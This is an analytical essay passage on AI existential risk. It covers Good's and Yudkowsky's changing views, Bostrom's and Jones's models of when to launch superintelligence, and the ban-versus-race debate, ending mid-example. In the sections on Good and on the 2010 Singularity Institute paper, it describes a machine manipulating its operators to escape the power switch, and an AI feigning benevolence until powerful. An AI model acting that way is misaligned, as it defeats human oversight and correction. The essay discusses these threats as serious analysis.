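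Different people answered the three questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues consider the answers mostly consistent. They also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. One could replace each share with a range of probabilities, but a range around 9% would have to be wide to cover how much the answers vary when the question changes.

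More specific questions are easier to interpret but cover less. LEAP's threshold for catastrophe is the death of 10% of the world's population. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts put the chance of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, with no assumption about the pace of progress. The experts who rated the 24 risks gave most of them more than 10% over about the same period, but in that survey a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic. Both results could be quoted as "the chance of an AI catastrophe", though they differ by a factor of more than thirty. LEAP's threshold also excludes a peaceful but permanent loss of human control, which many people would consider an existential catastrophe.

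## I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky: the same forecast, opposite verdicts

Experts disagree about how superintelligence would turn out, and the British statistician I. J. Good and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky each changed his mind about this. Both at first wanted superintelligence built soon and later thought it would probably be a disaster, though they still expected it to be built.

### Good's case for building the machine early

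Good had seen computers help win a war. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was the main statistician under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking centre, and produced more than half the theory for using Colossus, an early electronic computer. In the late 1950s he spent a few weeks at IBM, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network.

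*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes a 1959 lecture for IBM in which Good argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. The result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on "how the problem is handled by the machines". He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

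Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) was optimistic. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and called it "cheap at the price". He saw a danger that rival machines would come into conflict, and wanted a single machine under United Nations control. But if the first two machines appeared in America and Russia, he expected them to hold a summit and join into one.

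The best-known statement came in 1965. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, which is superintelligence under an older name. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.
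2. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.
3. Someone will probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.
4. Without one, humanity will probably not survive.
5. The machine will be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.
6. Human survival is worth a great deal.

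Therefore, people should try to build one early.

Good stated step 5 only as a proviso and hardly argued for step 4. He wrote that the machines might solve problems created by "microbes and men". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat says he thinks Good meant the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. Barrat also points out that people who quote Good's paper usually leave out the opening sentence and the proviso.

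The conclusion depends little on the forecast in step 3. Someone could put the chance of the machine being built by 2000 at only 20% and still accept the conclusion, as long as more effort would raise that chance. Rejecting steps 4 and 5 would remove the reason to hurry, even for someone who put the chance at 90%.

### What the machine would be worth

Good also attempted a cost-benefit calculation. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion or more to the world. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more than one Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought it might not be extravagant to value the machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times £100 billion, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone could raise more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, to build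 it.

Whether success would be good or bad matters far more than the budget. If it could only be good, these figures would justify almost any attempt, since spending a millikeynes to win a megakeynes breaks even when the chance of success is one in a billion. Suppose instead that a project has a one in 1,000 chance of producing the machine, and that a docile machine is worth plus one megakeynes and an uncontrolled one minus one megakeynes. The project's expected value is +200 keyneses if 60% of such machines would be docile, and −200 keyneses if 40% would be. The cost, a thousandth of a keynes, is trivial in both cases. Raising the chance of building the machine to one in 100 changes these values to +2,000 and −2,000, so a more confident forecast makes the expected gain or loss larger without helping anyone decide whether to go ahead.

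Good might not have put the bad outcome at minus one megakeynes. In a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes, he imagined that machines had replaced humanity and were not conscious. He valued this "zombie world" at zero, and societies in which most people live in misery at less than zero. If humanity is going to die out anyway, as step 4 suggests, then a world without the machine is also worth roughly zero in the long run, and building the machine seems to risk nothing. Even with a 40% chance of docility, the project in the example would be worth +400 keyneses. People who think humanity has a decent chance without the machine should reject that calculation, because it leaves out what humanity could lose.

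By 1970 Good was also worrying about how to control the machine. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. He replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the matter, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He argued that even a small chance of the machine coming soon justified this work, because the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad". His recommendation holds whether the machine's arrival would be good or bad, provided that discussion can improve the result.

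### "Extinction" in place of "survival"

When the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a short autobiography in the third person. Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant after Good died in 2009. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that we are lemmings, and that "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over" because of international competition.

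Good evidently still expected somebody to build the machines, since they could not take over otherwise. He gave no date in the passage Barrat quotes, and with two years of the century left, he may well have given up on his old deadline. But a later date would not explain the reversal. Someone who moves the machine's arrival from 1990 to 2050 might conclude that it will come too late to save us, but the delay is no reason to think it will kill us.

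His mention of the Cold War suggests that he may have stopped believing step 4. Suppose that in 1965 he gave humanity a 30% chance of survival without the machine and 70% with it. If the end of the Cold War raised the chance without the machine to 90% and left the chance with it at 70%, building the machine would now lower the chance of survival by 20 points. His advice could therefore have reversed even if his opinion of the machine had not changed.

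The reason he gave concerns step 5. In 1962 he had expected American and Russian machines to merge peacefully, but in 1998 he expected international competition to make control impossible. In *The human era is ending*, Gray (2023) gives a different explanation, that Good came to think the machines would amend their own programming and outwit any rules meant to keep them friendly. That may be right, and it fits the worry about the power switch, but Good mentions only competition in the passage.

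### An outcome nobody can change

In 1998, Good expected a catastrophe and recommended nothing. If he was right that nobody could prevent an AI takeover or make it go better, no recommendation would have increased expected value.

Suppose a machine takeover has a 90% chance of happening and would be worth −10,000, and a government is considering a ban on AI research that would itself do 1 unit of harm. If the ban leaves the chance at 90% and the takeover just as bad, the shift term is zero. The arrival and no-arrival terms contain only that harm, so the ban is worth −1. It would still be worth −1 if the takeover were worth −10 million. However bad an outcome is, a consequentialist has no reason to try to prevent it unless some available act might change it.

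Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) make the same point in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written on behalf of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They say they do not see it as their job to predict whether the intelligence explosion will go well or badly, because if the outcome were "predetermined" there would be no point in intervening. "Predetermined" has to mean that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. The student who thought studying was wasted effort should still study even if earlier causes fix his result, because studying is one of those causes.

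Suppose the government thinks the ban has only a 1% chance of working, and that a working ban would lower the chance of takeover by one percentage point. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1, which is already enough to offset the ban's downside. If the takeover is valued at −10 million instead, the gain is 1,000. Someone who believes the outcome would be that bad needs very strong grounds for believing that nothing can be done. Good offered only one clause about international competition.

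Who "we" are also matters. In the popular legend, no single lemming can turn the herd from the cliff, but the herd could turn if all the lemmings did. Similarly, one country that stopped developing AI alone might have no influence, while several that stopped together might have a lot. Gray denies that humanity can act as a single agent and sees no chance of a pause in AI development. But he thinks some societies might opt out of the technology or learn to use it mostly for good, and those societies would still have choices to make.

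Finally, people can prepare for things they cannot prevent. A forecast of rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, though not to try to stop the rain. An umbrella is worth more if it rains, so its value is included in the arrival term.

Yudkowsky and colleagues held a view close to Good's on whether anyone could stop the machines. They thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it offers. But unlike Good, they saw work to do, because they believed people could still influence what the machines would want. They therefore expected little from the shift term and a great deal from the arrival term.

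### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky later began a long paper on intelligence explosions with Good's 1965 definition of the ultraintelligent machine. As a teenager, he had shared the younger Good's enthusiasm. In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, he wanted people to create greater-than-human intelligence as soon as possible to end death, disease and poverty. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up AI.

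In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of essays about mistakes in his earlier thinking, including *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He had assumed that a superintelligence, being much smarter than us, would know better than we do what is right and would therefore do it. When people on a mailing list objected that there might be no objective morality for it to find, he argued that this possibility could be ignored. A superintelligence would discover the meaning of life and act on it if there was one, and if there wasn't, nothing would matter and so nothing would be lost. He concluded that there was no reason to hold back in either case.

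This resembles the dominance arguments that let people choose without a forecast. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that superintelligence is worth +100 if life has a meaning and 0 if it does not. Its expected value is then +50, and it stays positive as long as there is some chance that life has a meaning. But both values are doubtful. The +100 is doubtful because a machine could work out what is right and still not act on it. The 0 is doubtful because people would still have lives they want to continue, even if no moral argument would persuade every possible mind. Yudkowsky later identified his error as treating "right" as if it meant "compelling to any mind whatever". If the machine would kill everyone in both cases, and that is worth −100, the expected value is −100.

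Good had considered a more cautious version of this idea in a 1982 paper that lukeprog quotes. He observed that philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, and suggested that one might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve them. That plan requires the machine to be good at philosophy and safe enough to leave people able to use the answer.

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. By 2001 he was writing about how to design an AI with benevolent goals, at first largely as a precaution. Over the next few years he concluded that building a superintelligence without solving that problem would be fatal, and that his own earlier plan could have destroyed the world. (He publicly called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs in 2023, and repeated the call with Nate Soares in 2025.)

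The 2010 paper contains the reasoning that replaced the old assumption. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would not need to hate people to kill them, because it could have other uses for the energy and materials they need to live. They also argue that greater intelligence would not correct its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to be killed. By the same reasoning, an AI that can foresee the effects of changing its goals will usually keep the ones it has, good or bad. Since human values are very complicated, an AI is unlikely to end up with them by accident. It might also pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop.

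Yudkowsky and his co-authors still expected an intelligence explosion at some point, and still thought that a well-designed AI could help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks. But they wrote that nobody could be very confident of human-level AI within the next few decades, so greater certainty that superintelligence was near does not explain the change in his advice.

Some invented figures, which keep the earlier scale of ±100 and the 80% chance of arrival, show how much follows from the one belief that changed. The young Yudkowsky might have thought that 95% of arrivals would go well, and the older one that only 10% would unless someone solved the problem of goals.

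| | 95% of arrivals go well | 10% of arrivals go well |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of arrival | +90 | −80 |
| Raising the chance of arrival by 5 points | +4.5 | −4 |
| Making every arrival go well | +8 | +144 |

Hurrying is worthwhile at the higher figure, where even perfect safety research would add little, but it does harm at the lower one, where research on goals is very valuable. Yudkowsky changed his advice about both hurrying and research, in line with the arithmetic.

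### Are these only biographies?

People change their minds for many reasons and may misjudge their own. Yudkowsky described his early beliefs years after he had given them up, and Good left only a few sentences about his change of mind. Their stories are weak evidence about what usually changes people's minds, and no evidence that their later opinions were correct, since a person can move from a true belief to a false one.

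Good's writings provide a check on the claim that the forecast determines the advice. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would be built in 1978, and in 1965 he said only that it was "more probable than not" by 2000, but he favoured building it both times. His advice changed when he lost faith in human control. In 1962 he also thought that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress in science would lie with "specially bred men and women". The forecast affected which route he would back, but he wanted the explosion in either case.

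The logical point holds even if either man misremembered his reasons. If a good arrival is worth g more than a world without superintelligence, a catastrophic arrival is worth h less, and a share q of arrivals go well, then arrival is worth qg − (1 − q)h on average. This is zero when q = h/(g + h), so if g and h are both 100, the break-even share is 50%. The probability of arrival does not appear in the formula. Someone whose estimate of q falls from above the break-even share to below it should therefore stop wanting to make superintelligence more likely, whether they think its chance of arriving is 20% or 95%.

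## Bostrom and Jones: how the choice of values changes the best policy

Good and Yudkowsky changed their advice after changing their minds about how superintelligence would turn out, but people who agree on both its probability and how it would turn out can still want different policies. Suppose Fay and Gil both think there is an 80% chance that some company will soon be able to launch a superintelligence. They agree that launching it at once would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of safety research would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. Fay cares about everyone who might ever live, while Gil cares only about people alive today. Fay could reasonably want the company to wait about 29 years, and Gil about eight months.

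The 80% probability they agree on doesn't help settle this, because it affects the size of the expected gain or loss from waiting, but not whether it is a gain or a loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written papers from both starting points, 23 years apart.

### When every possible life counts

Fay holds the total view, on which the best future has the greatest sum of welfare, counting people who may or may not come to exist. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how much would be lost, on this view, by delaying the development of advanced technology. He supposed that people could eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. By his estimate, each second of delay in settling it loses about 10^14 potential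 lives. If human minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should still put safety before speed. At the lower rate, a year's delay loses about 3 × 10^21 lives, but extinction would lose at least a billion times as many because galaxies last for billions of years.

Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with every year worth the same. Raising its probability by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. A delay of 10 million years loses at most that much. This is why Bostrom could say that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

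The total view doesn't support a permanent ban, though. What Bostrom wants to maximise is the probability that colonisation will *eventually* occur. If people can't settle other stars without superintelligence, never building it loses nearly as much as extinction does, because ten billion people on one planet are a negligible fraction of 10^23. If Fay had to choose between launching today and never launching, she might well launch, even at a risk far above 20%. She prefers to wait because waiting lowers the risk and keeps the good future available. (This assumes that a future run by machines after a takeover would be worth nothing, which some philosophers dispute.)

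### When only existing people count

Gil holds a person-affecting view, which counts only the welfare of people who exist or will exist whatever we do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows from counting only people alive now. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

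His simplest model offers two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

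(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x can be as high as 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after such a launch. Someone with a constant yearly risk of death m can expect to live 1/m more years. The life a person gives up by launching is therefore worth q₀/m₀, and the life they might gain is worth q₁/m₁. Launching is better when q₁/m₁, multiplied by the chance of surviving the launch, is greater than q₀/m₀.

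The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the tolerable risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

Launching makes the arrival of superintelligent AI certain, and never launching rules it out. The shift term therefore contains the whole comparison, and this condition does not include a forecast of arrival.

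Even someone who counts only existing people can object to adding up their years in this way. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would then pass the test. The average is 42 years, which is more than 40. Gil could reject that launch because he cares how the years are distributed, without giving any weight to future generations.

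People may also value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails. He allows for this with a standard curve. At its middle setting, which comes from research on health choices, the value of a life grows as its length to the power 0.74. If we treat the 40 and 1,400 years as certain, this setting lowers the tolerable risk from 97% to about 93%.

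### How long to wait

Most real choices are about when to launch, so Bostrom's next model lets safety research continue before the launch. The chance that launching kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage of its current value each year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 when it falls by 10% a year), life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

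t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if t is negative. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
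| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

In the row for a 50% risk, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an earlier launch than moderate progress does. If safety progress cuts the risk by 1% a year, waiting one year raises the chance of surviving the launch from 50% to 50.5%, but 2.5% of people die during that year. An average person's chance of living to see a successful launch falls from 50% to about 49%, so they would do better with a launch today. At 10% a year, the same wait raises that chance to about 54%, and waiting remains worthwhile for 9.4 years. At 90% a year, the risk falls to 1% after 1.7 years, so waiting longer would gain very little.

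These launches are still dangerous. In the 9.4-year case, the launch has a 19% chance of killing everyone, and about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died before it happens. Gil accepts this because waiting longer would do the people he cares about more harm than good.

Two further value judgments move the date. The first is pure time preference, or caring less about a year of life the further away it is. The second is how much better life would be after a successful launch. For the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delays are:

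| Life after launch | No time preference | Discounting of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |

Discounting favours waiting if life after launch is only longer, because most of the benefit lies centuries away while the danger is immediate. But it favours an earlier launch if life is also much better, since an impatient person wants the improvement soon. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the best delay with 3% discounting would still be 3.6 years, because launching earlier would lower the chance of getting that life at all.

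Bostrom also points out that existing people have different interests. In the same case, without discounting, the best delay under the formula is about four months for someone with ten years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Their preferences can differ this much even if they agree about every risk and both think only of themselves. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, Bostrom expects the best date to move earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the idea that life adds little to a person's welfare after about 70 years, which would move the date later. He suspects this idea comes from associating old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end.

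### Fay's calculation

Fay can reason in nearly the same way, but with a different downside to waiting. Each year of delay, 2.5% of the people Gil cares about die. On the total view, those deaths are bad but a tiny loss compared with the whole future. For Fay, the main downside to waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends humanity first.

Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by D. Binder that balances these two dangers. Roughly, one should wait until another year of safety work would reduce the risk from launching by no more than the background danger for that year. With a background danger of 0.1% a year, and Fay and Gil's shared estimates for the launch, Fay should wait 29 years. By then, the risk from launching would have fallen from 20% to just under 1%.

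A background danger of 1% a year would shorten her wait to about eight years. With no background danger and a good future lasting a billion years, she should wait about 160 years. Facts still matter a great deal to Fay, but the most important ones are about other threats to humanity, while Gil mainly needs to know how fast people die.

### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom doesn't present any of these dates as the best one all things considered, and he says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He leaves the total view for later work, along with what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

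One reason is that nobody controls the launch date in the way the model assumes. An attempt to pause AI development could come too early and discredit later attempts, push the work into less cautious countries or secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. In terms of the three-term formula, Bostrom's model is used to evaluate launch dates, but a government has to choose between acts that have uncertain effects on the date and other consequences too.

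Bostrom comes closest to giving advice with the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He suspects that safety research would progress fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers could test the real system and use it in their work. In a version of the model that assumes this burst of progress, it is often best to pause at that point for months or a few years. Reaching that point sooner can even be worthwhile, because the burst would start earlier. Without the burst, there would be much less reason to hurry to that point.

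### Whose welfare and which preferences

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper reckless. He thinks that restricting the analysis to existing people lets Bostrom tell critics he was only exploring one view, while policymakers may take the conclusion as advice. Häggström says Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first and postponing the other one. This complaint about the paper's likely effects may be fair, but it doesn't show a mistake in the calculations.

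A critic on LessWrong made a related objection, that the choice of moral framework determines the answer before any modelling. If only the present generation matters, and only AI can give it very long lives, then humanity should obviously gamble on AI. Bostrom replied that the paper's title states the restriction to existing people. He said he would not argue that this stance is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be one component of a more complicated view, and that working out the components separately is useful. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible future people.

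The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends, as long as everyone alive has a good life first. Nearly any politician, the critic argued, would call it terrible if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death.

This seems right about most people, and it affects the results. Another reader suggested assuming that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would accept a delay of nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. This modest concern for the future doubles the delay because life expectancy changes slowly around the date that maximizes it.

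Häggström argues that even a view limited to existing people should count what they want as well as their well-being, and many of them want humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses concern only for others who are alive now, and he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people an earlier one for their parents'. Concern for people not yet born does not cancel out this way. Häggström also guesses that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but if he is right, the acceptable risk would be far lower in a model based on people's preferences than in one based on years of life.

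He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. A consequentialist can accept this if people's preferences are part of what makes an outcome good, or if building it without consent would cause conflict. Someone who would demand consent even if it made the outcome worse appeals to a duty, and changing the numbers in Bostrom's model would not satisfy them.

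### Longer lives without superintelligence

In the go/no-go model, people who forgo superintelligence have 40 years left to live. DaystarEld, another commenter on LessWrong, objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives greatly without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could make the best launch date much later. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. DaystarEld complains that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but treats this possibility only as a side case.

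Suppose we add to the go/no-go model a 10% chance that ordinary medical research will give existing people the same 1,400 years. Their life expectancy without superintelligence is then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,400 = 176 years, and the tolerable risk falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, the tolerable risk is 49%.

Bostrom's paper offers a partial answer. He expects large reductions in mortality to come slowly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach most of the world. He also ran a version in which mortality falls to the 1,400-year level as soon as AGI becomes possible. The best pauses grew longer, though not dramatically with 3% discounting, and some became very long with a lower discount rate. His answer may be correct, but it depends on a forecast about medicine. Gil would need that forecast to choose a date even if Fay and Gil agreed on every probability about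 AI.

### Jones: consumption against extinction

The main benefit Bostrom considers is extra years of life. The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, starts instead with economic growth and asks under what conditions people should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI. In the simple version that Stanford GSB describes, AI brings extraordinary growth but also a 1% chance each year of ending the world.

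Suppose consumption grows by 10% a year with the AI, and people can switch it off at any time and keep the consumption they have reached. Another year with the AI is worthwhile if 10% more consumption is worth more than avoiding a 1% chance of losing everything. This holds as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. How long people should keep the AI running therefore depends on how the value of life, measured in consumption, rises as they get richer.

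Economists describe this with a utility curve, which shows how much welfare people get from each level of consumption. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, whether it takes someone from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. Suppose a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. On the logarithmic curve, that ratio rises by 0.1 each year and reaches ten after 40 years. People would then be about 55 times richer and would have run a 33% risk of extinction, which matches the 1-in-3 gamble Jones reports for logarithmic utility.

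With other curves, the welfare gained from extra consumption falls off faster. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how fast, and it is 1 for the logarithmic curve. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much welfare as the doubling before. The ratio in the example then reaches ten after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%. The growth rate and the yearly risk are the same in both cases, so the result changes only because people get a different amount of welfare from becoming richer.

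With a coefficient of 2, welfare also has a ceiling. In the example, unlimited consumption would be worth only a sixth more than today's, so someone who could have it immediately should refuse if the chance of extinction were greater than one in seven. The logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones notes that his findings extend even to a singularity, in which growth becomes explosively fast.

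Jones's results become less cautious if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, which, according to Bostrom's summary of the paper, greatly increases the risk that people should tolerate. A person who would get little from a second car might still value another 20 years of life very much. Much of the gap between Bostrom's 97% and Jones's lower figures therefore comes from different factual assumptions about what superintelligence would provide, and only part of it comes from values.

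The best policy also depends on the available alternatives. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model with the options of pausing deployment to work on safety and of getting some growth without advanced AI. The paper finds that these options weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because the dangerous option has to offer more when people can get part of the benefit safely.

### The same risk on four utility curves

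Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner extend this analysis in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. In one, humans keep making the important decisions and the economy grows at 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over those decisions and growth may reach 30%, but there is some probability that the AI's goals conflict with human welfare and everyone dies immediately.

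W₀ is the total discounted welfare of the first future, and W_A is that of the second if it goes well. Extinction counts as zero. If the probability of extinction is p, the planner should accept the takeover when (1 − p)W_A is greater than W₀, or equivalently when p is below 1 − W₀/W_A. With discounting of 3% a year and growth of 30%, the upper limits on p are as follows.

| Risk aversion | Highest tolerated chance of immediate extinction | Choice if the chance is 10% |
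|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any chance below 100% | takeover |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | takeover |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | no takeover |
| 2 | 0.001% | no takeover |

Two planners who agree that the chance of extinction is 10% should make opposite choices if one uses the logarithmic curve and the other uses 1.5. For the second planner, the risk is more than 30 times too high. More evidence about AI would not bring them together unless it moved their shared estimate below 0.28% or above 45%.[^2]

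Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most estimates from people's behaviour are in that range. They warn that these estimates describe how individuals trade off consumption at different times, and may not describe how willing humanity is to risk extinction. They also worry that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and chief executives who are unusually willing to take risks.

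The tiny limits in the last two rows depend on a further value judgment about how poor someone must be before life has no value to them. The published results fit a model in which today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. On the 1.5 curve, people today would already have more than 99% of the welfare that any amount of consumption could provide, so faster growth would be worth almost no risk. If today's consumption were only 100 times that level, the limit on that curve would be about 6% instead of 0.28%, and the planner would accept a 5% risk but still refuse a 10% one.

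If the planner is more patient, discounting the future at 0.2% a year instead of 3%, the tolerated risk on the logarithmic curve rises from 45% to 88%, because the enormous wealth of later centuries counts for more. On the 1.5 curve, the tolerated risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so a patient planner has little reason to gamble on getting there sooner.

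Growiec and Prettner also consider a takeover that is certain to end in extinction, but only after some years of rapid growth. Whether a planner would accept it still depends on the curve. With the same 3% discounting and 30% growth, the planner with the logarithmic curve would accept extinction if it came at least 42 years after the takeover, while the planner with the 1.5 curve would require at least 196 years. Fay, who doesn't discount future lives, would strongly object to both choices.

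### Spending on safety

Some policies are less sensitive to these values. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from how much people value avoiding ordinary risks of death. This implies that a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger from AI falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

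*Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, reaches a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on prevention, while the argument from future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Gil and Fay could therefore both vote for a larger safety budget. They would disagree about how large it should be and whether to delay the launch once more spending would add little safety.

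[^2]: Growiec and Prettner's text gives the limit for the 1.5 curve as 0.0028%, but their table lists it as a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

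## A ban or a race: opposite policies from the same short forecast

Fay and Gil could each pick a date because Bostrom's model has a single launch that somebody controls. In reality, several companies and at least two governments are competing. People who expect superintelligence soon disagree about whether to stop the competition or win it. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies must build superintelligence first.

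### What each side assumes

The ban would cover chips, datacentres and research. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that nobody knows how capable an AI must be before it becomes dangerous, so preventing superintelligence for decades means stopping AI research and development entirely. They think governments could do this because only a few firms can make advanced AI chips, and training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 such chips, in buildings that satellites can spot. People could keep using existing systems such as ChatGPT, under inspection. Governments would outlaw the riskier research and its publication.

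Aschenbrenner predicts in the last chapter of his series, *V. Parting Thoughts*, that "before the decade is out, we will have built superintelligence." In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological lead that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. He expects China to compete by building power plants and datacentres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. He therefore wants the United States to expand its computing power, secure its laboratories against spies, and stay far enough ahead to slow down when safety requires it.

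| Premise | The ban | The race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival without the policy | High, with no date attached | Very high by 2030 |
| Chance of catastrophe given arrival | Near certain with anything like present techniques | Serious but manageable |
| What rivals would do | Join the ban once their leaders understand the danger | Race, steal, and break any treaty |
| What the policy changes | Whether anyone builds superintelligence in the next few decades | Who builds it first, and how much time they have for safety |
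| What people lose by waiting | Decades of benefits from better AI | Those benefits, and perhaps their freedom if a dictatorship wins |

### Changing one premise at a time

Neither side gives figures for all five premises, so the figures below are invented. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within 30 years. A good outcome from superintelligence is worth +100, a catastrophe −100, and 30 years without superintelligence 0.

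If 95% of arrivals end in catastrophe, the average arrival is worth 5 − 95 = −90. A ban that halves the chance of arrival and does 5 units of harm, including the lost benefits of ordinary AI, is then worth 0.4 × 90 − 5 = +31.

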